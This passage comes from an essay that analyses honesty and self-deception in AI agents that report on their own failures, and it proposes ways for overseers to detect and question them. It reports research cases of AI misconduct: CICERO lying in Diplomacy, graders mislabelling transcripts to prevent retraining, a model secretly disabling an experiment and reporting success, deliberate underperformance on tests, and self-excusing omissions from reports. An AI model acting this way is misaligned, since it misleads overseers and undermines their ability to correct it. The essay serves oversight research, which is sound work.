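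1. Honesty requires a speaker to take care that her assertions are true, and not only that they match her beliefs.
2. The self-excusing agent had the evidence about its conduct and handled it in a biased way.
3. The agent could have noticed the bias or corrected it.
4. Its report therefore falls short of honesty, although it is not a lie.

### Does honesty require care?

The mathematician William Clifford made the best-known case for something like premise 1 in his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. People have suggested to him that it may be unsafe, which worries him. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, and talks himself into sincerely believing that it will survive this one. It sinks in mid-ocean. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that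 belief on the evidence he had, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* describes the owner as fully aware of the ship's condition. That makes him sound more like a liar than he does in the essay, where he has warnings and doubts but no certain knowledge.

The shipowner may seem reckless rather than dishonest, since his wrong was risking other people's lives. Clifford's second example is closer to the reporting agent's case. The members of a society publicly accuse a religious minority of taking children from their families. They believe the charge, but an inquiry finds that it is false and that they could easily have discovered this. Their neighbours then distrust their judgement and also stop regarding them as honourable. The accusers did wrong by what they said, and their sincerity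 does not excuse it.

Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics reply that we don't directly control our beliefs, and others that the rule is too strict. Mike Martin objects that many self-deceptions are isolated and fairly harmless, and thinks self-deception is wrong only in proportion to the immorality it leads to. Premise 1 can withstand these objections because it is weaker than Clifford's rule. It covers only what people assert, and the care it requires can vary with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar proposal by Linehan, that our duty to examine a belief grows with the harm that acting on it might do. The overseers may use the agent's "Yes" to decide how closely to watch it, so the agent ought to take a good deal of care in answering.

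The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler called self-deceit itself a form of dishonesty. His sermon *Upon Self-Deceit* discusses King David, who slept with another man's wife and then arranged the man's death. Almost a year later, the prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb. David is furious and says the rich man deserves to die, and Nathan replies that David is that man. David had sound moral standards but had not applied them to himself. Butler writes that this disposition "is unfairness, it is dishonesty, it is falseness of heart".

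Butler argues that self-deceivers usually partly suspect where their fault lies. He compares them to people who are spending their way to ruin and stop looking at their accounts because they know in a general way that things are bad. When the money runs out, they say truthfully that they had no idea how much they owed. Nobody accepts this as an excuse, because what they did know was the reason they didn't look.

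This is a good argument against an agent that avoids the page of its log that counts the omissions. But it supports premise 1 less than it seems to. A man who says "my finances are fine" while suspecting that he is nearly bankrupt claims more confidence than he has, and we can criticise him for that by the standard of sincerity alone. Butler says only that such a suspicion is "perhaps" always present. Premise 1 matters most for agents that have no such suspicion, such as Mele's Rex, who may never have doubted that the referees had misunderstood him.

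Christian Miller, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, ties dishonesty to intention. In a summary of his book *Honesty* (2021) for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), he says that honest behaviour is centrally a matter of not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them. This is meant to explain what lying, cheating and stealing have in common. *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency* explains that, on his view, a cheat tries to make others think he is following rules that he knows he is breaking, and a thief presents as his own something he doesn't believe is his. The self-excusing agent's "Yes" matches what the agent believes, so it would not count as dishonest on this account. Miller accepts this implication. In *Can We Be Honest* (2026), an interview in Miller's Book Review, he says that people who called the Earth flat 4,000 years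 ago were honest but mistaken, and that a sincere conspiracy theorist can be honest today.

However, he also counts self-deception among the failings opposed to honesty. He says that forming a belief self-deceptively "would clearly be dishonest". Someone who believes in a flat Earth because of a very sheltered upbringing is honest in both forming and stating the belief, while a self-deceiver is honest only in stating it. Miller calls the self-deceiver's failing a lack of intellectual honesty. By this standard, the agent was honest in answering its overseers but not in reading its log.

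This is a sensible way to divide the case, but it is hard to reconcile with Miller's definition. If Mele is right, a self-deceiver need not intend to distort anything, and may never have believed anything different from what she says. Miller's example is a man who ignores the needle marks on his best friend's arms because he wants to keep believing that the friend doesn't use drugs. The man chooses to ignore the evidence, so one could stretch the definition to include him. It is much harder to include Sid, who paid attention to everything Roz did and misread it. Miller would have to say that Sid was not dishonest at all, or drop the word "intentionally" for intellectual honesty.

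Premise 1, by contrast, covers too much. *Notes on Honesty*, a forum post, says that honesty requires some diligence before one speaks. It describes an acquaintance who passes on mystical ideas with such poor judgement that she seems as dishonest as she is foolish. Most people would probably just call her foolish. As far as we know, she has no stake in these ideas, and she may be equally careless about ideas she dislikes, whereas the self-excusing agent is careless only where it benefits. A narrower premise would apply to the agent but not to the acquaintance: an honest speaker does not let her own interest decide what she believes about the things she vouches for.

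Overseers have a good practical reason to demand this much. If sincerity were a complete defence, an agent could escape every charge of dishonesty by coming to believe its convenient falsehoods, which Evans and colleagues feared would happen if developers penalised only lies. But this doesn't show that the standard is already part of what people mean by honesty.

### Could the agent have done better?

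Premise 2 is true of the self-excusing agent by stipulation, but it would be harder to establish for a real system. In most of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the models had no record of their conduct to misread. Even when a system has its full log, one would have to show that it was biased, since a few of its 12 excuses might be good and an unbiased reader can also make mistakes.

Neil Levy (2004) objects to premise 3. He calls self-deception "a kind of mistake" and thinks we should stop presuming that self-deceivers are responsible for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people can resist a bias only if something warns them of it, and that the bias often keeps them from noticing the warning. If the agent's wish for a good verdict has made every excuse look convincing, the agent has no doubts and therefore no reason to check. Levy targets accounts like Mele's,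 on which the self-deceiver need never have believed the truth. If Butler is right that a suspicion remains, the agent does have a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on Levy's view, self-deceivers seem to lack control over being the sort of people who deceive themselves.

Mele argued in 2001 that people can often recognise and resist the influence of their desires, particularly on questions they think important, although how often they can is a matter for experiment. DeWeese-Boyd replied to Levy in 2007 that self-deceivers often know that their desires and emotions could bias them, and can act on that knowledge. This is much easier than noticing a bias in a particular belief at the time, and does not depend on noticing one.

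Butler had made a stronger version of the same point. He says that almost everyone judges himself too favourably, so a person who has never caught himself doing so can more or less assume that this bias has misled him badly. He also recommends asking which accusation an enemy would be most likely to make and other people most ready to believe. An agent with no doubts about itself could still ask that question, and "it leaves failures out of its reports" would be an obvious answer.

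The experiments on people give Mele and DeWeese-Boyd some support. Batson's participants acted fairly in front of a mirror, and people who knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions. But the experimenters supplied the mirror and the warning, so these results show that people can correct a bias when prompted, while Levy's question was whether they would think to do so by themselves. The evidence on language models is no more decisive. Greenblatt's models admitted their omissions as soon as he asked. But Claude Opus 4.6 resolved to ignore the bet about giraffes' spots and still moved its estimate to the side that helped the good cause, so knowing about a possible bias and intending to resist it may not be enough.

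The dispute also depends on what sort of control responsibility requires. Levy relies on a theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, a person is responsible for what a mechanism in her produces if that mechanism can recognise reasons to do otherwise and would act on them in at least some possible circumstances. A wish that distorts evidence doesn't look like such a mechanism. Dana Nelkin replies that the person, not the mechanism, must be able to respond to reasons. The agent's wish may not respond to them, but the agent might still be able to decide to read its log again. Yet Nelkin also thinks Mele's account makes self-deception too hard to avoid, because it lets almost any desire drive the bias, and it seems unreasonable to expect people to guard against all of them. She thinks self-deception always comes from a desire to hold the belief in question, which would make it easier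 to avoid because people could watch for that one desire.

Van Loon argues that the discussion should focus on control over beliefs, not actions. She holds that self-deceivers recognise evidence against their belief and react to it in a wide range of circumstances, but react badly. If she is right, the agent's 12 excuses count against it, because it would not have needed them unless it had registered each omission as something to explain. Galeotti drops the appeal to control and holds self-deceivers responsible because they had evidence that their reasoning was below standard and failed to recognise it. She also points out that they feel regret and shame once they see what they have done. The shame is weak evidence of responsibility, because people also feel terrible about injuries they caused purely by accident.

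Clifford considered an objection that would avoid much of this difficulty. Perhaps the shipowner's action was wrong but his belief was not. He could have been certain that his ship was sound and still have had her examined, since other people's lives depended on it. Clifford agreed that this was his duty but thought the belief was wrong as well, because nobody with a settled belief can investigate it fairly. The objection is more useful for premise 3 than Clifford's reply, because an agent that can't give up its good opinion of itself can still hand over its log, or add to its "Yes" that it left out 12 of its last 20 failures. Even if Levy is right about the agent's belief, the agent probably has control over its report.

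Premise 3 is therefore easier to defend if it says that the agent could have noticed the bias, corrected it or allowed for it in what it told the overseers. It would still be false of some agents. An agent whose training had stopped it from ever considering that its view of itself might be biased would have no reason to qualify its report.

With these changes the conclusion follows, but "falls short of honesty" is a weaker charge than "dishonest". In the interview with Miller's Book Review, Miller says that there is a middle ground between honesty and dishonesty. A student who refrains from cheating only because he fears punishment behaves honestly from a poor motive, and is neither an honest person nor a dishonest one. The self-excusing agent's report seems to belong in the same middle ground, because the agent says what it believes, but its own interest produced the belief.

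Immanuel Kant would have objected to the conclusion that the report is not a lie. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he condemned lies told to oneself more harshly than most deceptions, because they let people disguise their motives and believe they are acting from duty. But if lying requires disbelieving what one says, lying to oneself brings back the static paradox. One can share Kant's worry about disguised motives without calling self-deception a lie.

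### Deception without intention

Researchers who study AI systems often want a test that doesn't depend on what a system believes or could have controlled. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome other than the truth. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that leads people to false beliefs and can be explained by some other outcome the system's training or operation promotes, whether or not the system literally has beliefs or goals.

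One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and conquest. Meta tried to make it largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to trick England, then promised to defend England. In another game, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and it later told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Whether or not CICERO believed what it said, such messages could help it win by making other players trust it.

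This definition doesn't make every biased instrument deceptive. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low because of a faulty spring systematically causes false beliefs, but the low reading promotes nothing. Now suppose that a company sells many designs of scale and keeps only the bestsellers, and that customers prefer scales that read low. After some years all of the company's scales read low, although nobody there has ever checked them. These scales seem to meet the definition, because the false beliefs they cause help to sell them.

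The definition picks out an important difference between the two kinds of scale, though it sounds odd to call a scale deceptive and one might prefer to call the company negligent. Replacing the spring fixes the first scale for good. If the company recalibrates its flattering scales but keeps choosing designs by sales, the error will probably return. Similarly, if an agent's excuses persist because clean-looking reports earn rewards, correcting the excuses without changing the rewards probably won't last.

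Park and colleagues sometimes apply their definition too broadly. When a language model repeats a common misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, they count it as deception because the model's training rewarded predicting text, not telling the truth. But the prediction would be just as good if no reader believed it. A photocopier also promotes an outcome other than truth and spreads any errors in the original, but those errors don't help it copy. The definition is more plausible if the false belief has to contribute to the outcome, as false beliefs did for CICERO and the flattering scales.

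Park and colleagues' treatment of self-deception raises the same problem. They call it a dangerous type of dishonesty and suggest that it may have begun to appear in models' explanations of their own answers. In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, read about a Black man and a white woman and had to say which of them was trying to buy drugs. One was fidgeting and the other was asking about prices. The model chose the man and cited his behaviour as evidence. When the researchers swapped the two behaviours, it chose him again and cited the other behaviour. Its explanations were systematically false, but it is hard to say what outcome they promoted. They may have been confabulations that served no purpose. Park and colleagues admit that self-deception is difficult to distinguish from ordinary error.

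### The four agents compared

The table applies Miller's account, the three-premise argument with the changes suggested above, and the stricter functional definition to the four agents that answered "Yes".

| Agent | Miller's account | Three-premise argument | Functional definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Dishonest | Dishonest, and a liar | Deceptive, if it does this regularly |
| Uninformed | Honest | Honest | Deceptive only if training favoured reassuring answers because overseers believed them |
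| Self-excusing | Honest in its answer, but not in how it reached its belief | Short of honesty, if it could have caught the bias or allowed for it | Deceptive, if its excuses persist because they help its reports to win approval |
| Vague | Dishonest if it knew the overseers meant more by "openness", otherwise honest | Short of honesty, if it settled on the weak meaning because that suited it | Deceptive, if the weak meaning persists because it misleads the overseers |

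The three-premise argument sets a lenient standard for the uninformed agent because it uses the narrower version of premise 1, which concerns only self-interest. Under the original version, the agent would also have to take care that its "Yes" was true. If it knew that it kept no memory of its jobs, it should have said so.

The vague agent resembles a husband whom Miller describes in the interview. His wife asks what he did last night, and he says he was at the bar with friends, leaving out that he then went home with another woman. Miller calls this dishonest, although every word is true, because the rest obviously matters to her. If the husband gave a colleague the same answer, he would be protecting his privacy. The overseers are in the wife's position because they asked about reported failures. But the husband knows what he is leaving out. If the vague agent has persuaded itself that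 its weak meaning is the natural one, Miller's account has the same difficulty with it as with the self-excusing agent.

### Blame, character and reliability

Some of this disagreement arises because "dishonest" can express three criticisms. It can mean that the agent is to blame for its report, that it has a defective character, or that nobody should rely on its word. An agent can deserve any one of these criticisms without deserving the others.

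Blame depends on control and on what was at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a mother who can't bear to think of her husband as a monster, and so persuades herself that he is not abusing their daughter. People understand why she did it but still blame her, because the danger to her daughter gave her a very strong reason to face the evidence. Nelkin thinks we have to judge each case by its stakes and by how hard the mistake was to avoid. If a developer rewarded a language model for reports that looked clean, much of the blame for its flattering answers presumably belongs to the developer. If Levy's argument succeeds, it shows that the agent isn't to blame, but it doesn't make the report any more accurate.

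Character is a disposition to behave in certain ways, so a single lapse proves little. Leaving out 12 failures in 20 looks like a habit, but it may be a narrow one. The agent might be scrupulous about other people's work and when answering direct questions. Butler warned against calling such people wholly false, because they have some real honesty. They know the sweeping accusation is untrue, so they conclude that none of it is true. Miller takes a similar view of the research on lying and cheating, and told the Blog of the APA that most people seem to have a mixed character, somewhere between honesty and dishonesty. An agent may also be blameless for a defect in its character if its training produced the defect and it never had a chance to notice.

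Reliability doesn't depend on the agent's motives or on whether it could have done better. The uninformed agent is sincere, blameless and perhaps of excellent character, but its "Yes" is still very weak evidence. Butler observes that people don't settle a dispute after hearing only one side, even when they have no reason to think the speaker means to deceive them, because they allow for the possibility that he has deceived himself. When Anthropic writes that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about themselves, it is asking for reliability, which sincerity cannot guarantee.

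A sincere agent can be a less reliable source than one that sometimes lies. Suppose overseers think each of two agents is 50% likely to have been open with them, and ask each whether it has been. The first always says "Yes" when it has been open. When it hasn't, it admits this 19 times in 20 and lies the other time. Its "Yes" is 20 times as likely if it has been open, so it should raise the overseers' confidence to about 95%. The second agent never lies, but it always concludes from its log that it has been open. It would say "Yes" either way, so its answer should leave their confidence at 50%.

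The three criticisms also call for different responses. Penalising dishonesty may deter the lying agent, which knows the penalty applies to it. The self-excusing agent will probably agree that dishonest agents deserve the penalty but think it doesn't apply to its own case, much as David condemned the man who stole the lamb without recognising himself.

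## How to question and check an agent that believes its own report

Showing an agent its log may help where a penalty would not if the agent has been making excuses to itself, but an agent that lies on purpose already knows what the log contains. The overseers therefore need to work out why the reporting agent's "Yes" was false before they choose a response.

### Signs of lying, innocent error and self-deception

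| Sign | Liar | Innocently mistaken agent | Self-deceiver | How useful is the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of its errors | They favour the agent where it expects people to believe it | They go both ways, unless its evidence or training was one-sided | They usually favour the verdict it wants | Weak |
| Response to rewards for accuracy | It becomes accurate at once if the truth now pays better | No change until it gets better evidence | Little change, or more careful excuses | Moderate if the errors vanish, weak if they persist |
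| Response to the record | It admits what it can no longer deny | It changes its verdict and its next prediction | It accepts the entries, excuses them and keeps its verdict | Moderate |
| Judgement of the same conduct in another agent | It sees both cases alike, but says whatever suits it | It judges both alike | It is harsher on the other agent | Strongest, if the evidence is identical |

Errors that flatter an agent are weak evidence of a motive, because a habit of speech can also produce them. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicted better conduct for themselves than for AI agents in general, but showed no clear sign of a motive. A better test is to change what the agent stands to gain and see whether its errors change direction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on models that grade other models. In the 18 transcripts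 to be graded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to help with political surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The grader had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such behaviour out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 trials. The rate was 3.3% when it was told this about transcripts labelled "compliant" instead.

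A reversal like this can reveal a motive, but not whether the grader believed its label. In one trial, Claude Mythos Preview wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered how that label would affect future models, and answered "compliant", which looks like a lie. In other trials, graders argued that the model had complied with some higher instruction by refusing, and they may have believed it.

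Rewards for accuracy test belief more directly. A liar knows the truth and can tell it once there is a reward for doing so, so a sudden improvement without new evidence suggests that the agent was lying, or at least not trying. If the errors persist, the overseers learn less, because the agent may be sincere, but it may also doubt that they will give the reward, or care more about something else. A reward mentioned in a prompt may not motivate a language model at all.

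Overseers can test how an agent responds to its record by asking for a prediction, showing it the log and asking again. Suppose the agent predicts that it will report 19 of its next 20 failures, and it reports 8. An innocently mistaken agent should then predict about 8 for the following 20. A self-excusing agent accepts that it left out 12, but decides that each was a special case and predicts 19 again. If its excuses are good, it should report about 19 in the next batch. If it reports about 8 again, the excuses were probably bad, though the agent may just be poor at learning from records. The overseers can check this by giving it another agent's log with the same numbers. If it predicts 8 for the other agent but 19 for itself, it can learn from records in general, so that isn't why it predicted 19.

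AI safety researchers found that a model judged its own conduct more leniently when asked about it in the same conversation than when shown the transcript and asked in the third person. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to find a secret number using a program that indicated whether each guess was too high or too low, but was right only 70% of the time. The program's code also revealed which file held the number, and the model often read the file instead. When the researchers continued the conversation and asked whether this had been legitimate, the model answered yes 80% of the time. When they showed it the transcript and asked in the third person, it never answered yes.

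This looks like self-excuse, but in answering the first question the model was also continuing its own train of thought, and may have stayed consistent with it for that reason. A fairer test would present the same log in the same format, in separate conversations, and change only the name at the top. If the agent excuses all 12 omissions when the log is labelled as its own and 5 when it is labelled as another agent's, the 7 extra excuses measure its bias. The other 5 may be good excuses. Even this test would miss an agent that has adopted a lax standard for everybody, as some of Konow's students did.

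Overseers can also mistake a misunderstanding for a motive. In one experiment, a maths test came with a file saying that if a model scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, apparently because it thought the user wanted it to. When the researchers made the user's intention clearer in two ways, R1 mostly stopped. The same changes stopped o3, an OpenAI model, but another researcher objected that confusion could not explain all of o3's behaviour. In his experiments, o3 had underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it had other consequences. The first group accepted that they had overstated their conclusion about o3. Each test on its own, clarifying the instructions or varying the consequences, gave decent evidence for a different explanation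 of o3's behaviour.

### Why lie detection misses sincere error

Lie detection checks whether an agent says what it believes. Investigators may ask the agent again when it has no reason to lie, have it mark its own statements as true or false, or use a probe on its activations. If the self-excusing agent really believes that it is open, its statements match its beliefs, and even a perfect lie detector won't flag it.

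Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately exclude such cases in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone, so a sincere error is not a lie. They chose this definition because lies in this sense are the only false statements that overseers could in principle detect with access to the model alone. To detect a sincere error, overseers need another source of information, such as the log.

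The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because Wang and colleagues also count a statement as a lie if the model generally knows it is false but is confused while making it. Kimi K2 Thinking defended its conduct while in the situation but condemned the same conduct when asked about it from outside, so under this definition it might count as a liar, or as a model with no settled belief. Overseers could catch an agent like that by changing how they ask, but no way of asking would catch one that believes its excuses.

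Finding a gap also requires knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because we can't confidently say which statements are deceptive. Tests like the MASK benchmark assume that when the prompt changes, a model still holds the belief it expressed in a neutral conversation.

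Smith and colleagues give two examples in which this assumption causes problems. They told Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. It kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, which suggests that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. A test of this kind would count that claim as a lie. They also gave Gemini a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which it was a guard hiding a possible security breach from the president. Gemini denied the breach, but it described the guard's posture and steady voice as if it were writing a story. When they told models given such prompts to stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to their real identity. So the first false statement may have been sincere and the second fictional, and neither is clearly an attempt to deceive.

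We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a good idea of what it wants. Researchers are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model. A model that only talks also has no actions apart from its statements, so when two statements conflict, we can't tell which one it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents which take real actions may be easier to study, since the most convincing evidence of deceit is behaviour that contradicts what someone says.

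Overseers can check an agent's excuse against its actions. Suppose the agent says it left out check 14 because the check is unreliable, but its log shows that it relied on check 14 every time the check passed. Then it does not treat the check as unreliable, and the overseers can reject the excuse without settling whether the agent was lying. It might have deceived itself and never noticed the inconsistency.

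### Training models to be honest

Wang and colleagues compared ways of making models more honest in five settings, using Claude models from 2024 and 2025:

- an ordinary model gave wrong answers when the user seemed to want to do harm;
- an ordinary model played a role that gave it a reason to lie;
- a fine-tuned model did badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password;
- a fine-tuned model followed instructions written in a code and denied doing so;
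- a fine-tuned model pursued a hidden goal and denied having one.

On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning them on examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. In one training example, the model plays a car mechanic instructed to downplay dangerous faults, and when a user asks whether it has any deceptive instructions, it admits that it does. Fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as computer code, had less effect, so losing the ability to lie doesn't fully explain the improvement.

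The results may not carry over to the self-excusing agent, because the researchers chose models they had reason to think already knew the truth. For instance, one model gave a malicious user the wrong answer but gave an innocent user the right one. The training taught such models to say what they knew. An agent that believes its excuses has nothing to admit, so making it more honest would not change its answer. The mechanic can also read the evidence against itself in its prompt, while the reporting agent has to review many small decisions and judge its reasons for each.

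The setting closest to a question about values had the worst results. An earlier team, which included some of the same researchers, had trained this model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI outputs, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide this. Prompting alone made it honest about this goal 10% of the time, and fine-tuning alone 36%. Some of its confessions named particular habits, including the chocolate, so it had learned more than a general readiness to confess. But Wang and colleagues are unsure how well it understood its own goal, so they don't know how high its honesty score could have gone.

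The models also judged whether their own transcripts contained falsehoods. A model rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer 82% of the time. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 88%. Simply asking worked well because the models had learned to tell certain lies but not to defend them in a separate conversation. But the self-excusing agent would probably defend its report wherever the subject came up.

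Asking repeatedly also helps to catch a liar, but an agent that believes its own false report would give the same answer each time. In the hidden-goal setting, asking four times with an honesty prompt was about as likely to produce at least one confession as asking the most honest version of the model once. One confession is enough if the overseers can check it.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to write a report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. During training, the main answer is rewarded for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't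 affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on the main answer can therefore keep the reward for it and gain more by admitting that it cheated.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a real solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer. The trick then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, though, the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the scorer accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than a second deception that works half the time.

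OpenAI tested this with a scorer that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the scorer got worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same scorer judged the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

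Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI's model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The figure could describe either a model that misbehaved in 44% of cases and hid a tenth of them, or one that misbehaved in 4.4% and hid them all. OpenAI says that its model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved, which fits the first better.

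Almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. OpenAI finds this reassuring because it means the model was rarely trying to mislead anyone. But overseers whose agent believes its own report are worried about these errors, so the result is much less reassuring for them.

The scoring may not help with such errors either. The scorer rewards a complete account supported by evidence, without checking whether the model broke an instruction, on the assumption that a true account is easier to support than an invented one. But the self-excusing agent can give a detailed and sincere account of why each of its 12 omissions was reasonable, and a scorer with no more information about the checks than the agent had might reward it. In the worst case, the training would produce better excuses.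 Scoring some confessions against an independent record would reduce this risk.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Where the model had misbehaved, training mainly made it admit this plainly instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), where confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the failed confessions on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. The reporting agent could similarly list its 12 omissions without mentioning that they made its work look better.

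A confession also covers only the latest answer, while a habit of leaving out failures shows up over many jobs. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to what they never thought to ask. They hope a model has an advantage in confessing to its own work because it can draw on the activations it had at the time, but they have not yet tested whether it describes its own transcripts more accurately than another model's. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage when models read records of conduct.

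### Considering the opposite

If an agent has misjudged evidence it already has, its overseers may achieve more by changing how it examines that evidence than by asking it to be more honest. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 participants, they prompted people to consider the opposite while weighing new evidence on social issues or testing their impressions of someone's personality. This reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that considering the opposite also reduces anchoring, the pull that a suggested number has on people's estimates. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less influenced by it.

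Telling someone to be fair does little if he thinks he already is, but asking him to consider the opposite gives him something specific to do. The overseers could ask the reporting agent to suppose that a reviewer has accused it of hiding failures, and to say which of the 12 omissions the reviewer would cite. For each failed check that the agent excused as unreliable, they could ask whether it would have said the same if the check had passed.

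A language model can write a fluent case for either side on request, so the arguments alone would show little. Overseers should check whether the agent's verdict changes and whether its next prediction is more accurate. They should also try the questions on agents with good records, because a method that makes every agent confess, like one that makes every agent say "Yes", can't distinguish accurate reports from inaccurate ones.

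### Accountability

Another remedy is to tell the agent that it will have to answer for its work, but this can backfire. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock asked when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse, and whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

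People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, and people who have committed themselves tend to defend what they did. The question "Do you share our commitment to openness?" invites both responses, because the agent can tell which answer the overseers want and has already left things out. It would be better to warn the agent before it starts work, and to have it sort failed checks into serious and trivial without knowing which failures were its own or how the overseers would like them sorted.

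Tetlock and Mellers, in a chapter on intelligence analysts for the National Academies, name other features of an audience that could matter, such as whether it tolerates dissent and whether it cares more about analysts' reasoning or the accuracy of their conclusions. Researchers on judgement have mostly favoured holding people to account for their reasoning, partly because people who answer only for results tend to think less flexibly and stick with failing plans. But the self-excusing agent can defend its reasoning at length, so its overseers need to check its results as well. It is also unclear how much of this research applies to language models, since a warning might change how a model reasons or only how it words its report.

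### Rewriting "Do you share our values?"

The original question doesn't define its value words, can be answered yes or no, and doesn't refer to a particular event. The overseers could replace it with questions that avoid all three faults, asking the first two before a batch of jobs and the rest afterwards.

| Question | What it rules out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "A report discloses a failed check if it names the check and says that it failed. How many of your next 20 failed checks will your reports disclose? Give a forecast, not a target." | A convenient meaning of "openness", or a promise in place of a forecast | The agent may lie, or disclose more only because someone is counting |
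| "What would you forecast for another agent with the same instructions?" | Mistaking a rosy view of all agents for a flattering view of itself | It may think its own case really is different |
| "Here are 40 failed checks from two agents, without names. Which should a report disclose?" | A standard that it relaxes only for itself | It may recognise its own work, or be too lax with everyone |
| "Which of your own 20 failed checks did your reports leave out?" | A general claim of openness that ignores the omissions | It may have altered the log |
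| "What is the best case that you should have disclosed each one?" | Excuses that it has never tested | It may argue well and change nothing |
| "How many of your next 20 will you disclose?" | An innocent mistake about its past rate, if the error continues | It may be poor at learning from any record |
| "What else have you left out that we would want to know?" | A truthful answer that relies on a gap in the questions | It may not have noticed anything else |

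In the earlier example with five readings of openness, fixing one reading beforehand made a "Yes" much stronger evidence of alignment. Lynch and colleagues' grading experiment shows that fixing a meaning can also improve a model's answers. When they specified that refusing, delaying or questioning an instruction counted as non-compliance, Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. However, 75.6% of its outputs then had no valid label, mostly because it refused, so it was correct only about 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of trials.

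Overseers should let the agent decline a question and count how often it does. A refusal is better than a wrong answer because the overseers can see it and ask about it. This will not stop every false answer. With the looser definition and an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of trials.

Precise questions about events can also expose what a general report leaves out. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly disabled it, and reported that the run had finished successfully. The fictional project leader then asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left out any changes. Gemini could no longer mislead her without telling a direct lie, and it admitted what it had done. This is one transcript, and another model might have lied.

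Such questions work differently on a self-deceiver. The self-excusing agent can sincerely say that it is open, but not that it disclosed check 14 when the log in front of it shows otherwise. The overseers should describe the event neutrally, since some of the models Blandfort and Pawar tested denied misconduct more firmly when the question included a detailed description of it.

A forecast also gives the overseers something to test. Suppose the agent forecasts that it will disclose 19 of 20 failures and it discloses 8. If each failure had an independent 95% chance of disclosure, a result of 8 or fewer would happen about once in 50 billion batches of 20. An agent that forecast 10 would get 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the same record would not count against its forecast. The forecast should also predict the agent's disclosures more accurately than the average rate for similar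 agents does, because the overseers could use that average without asking the agent.

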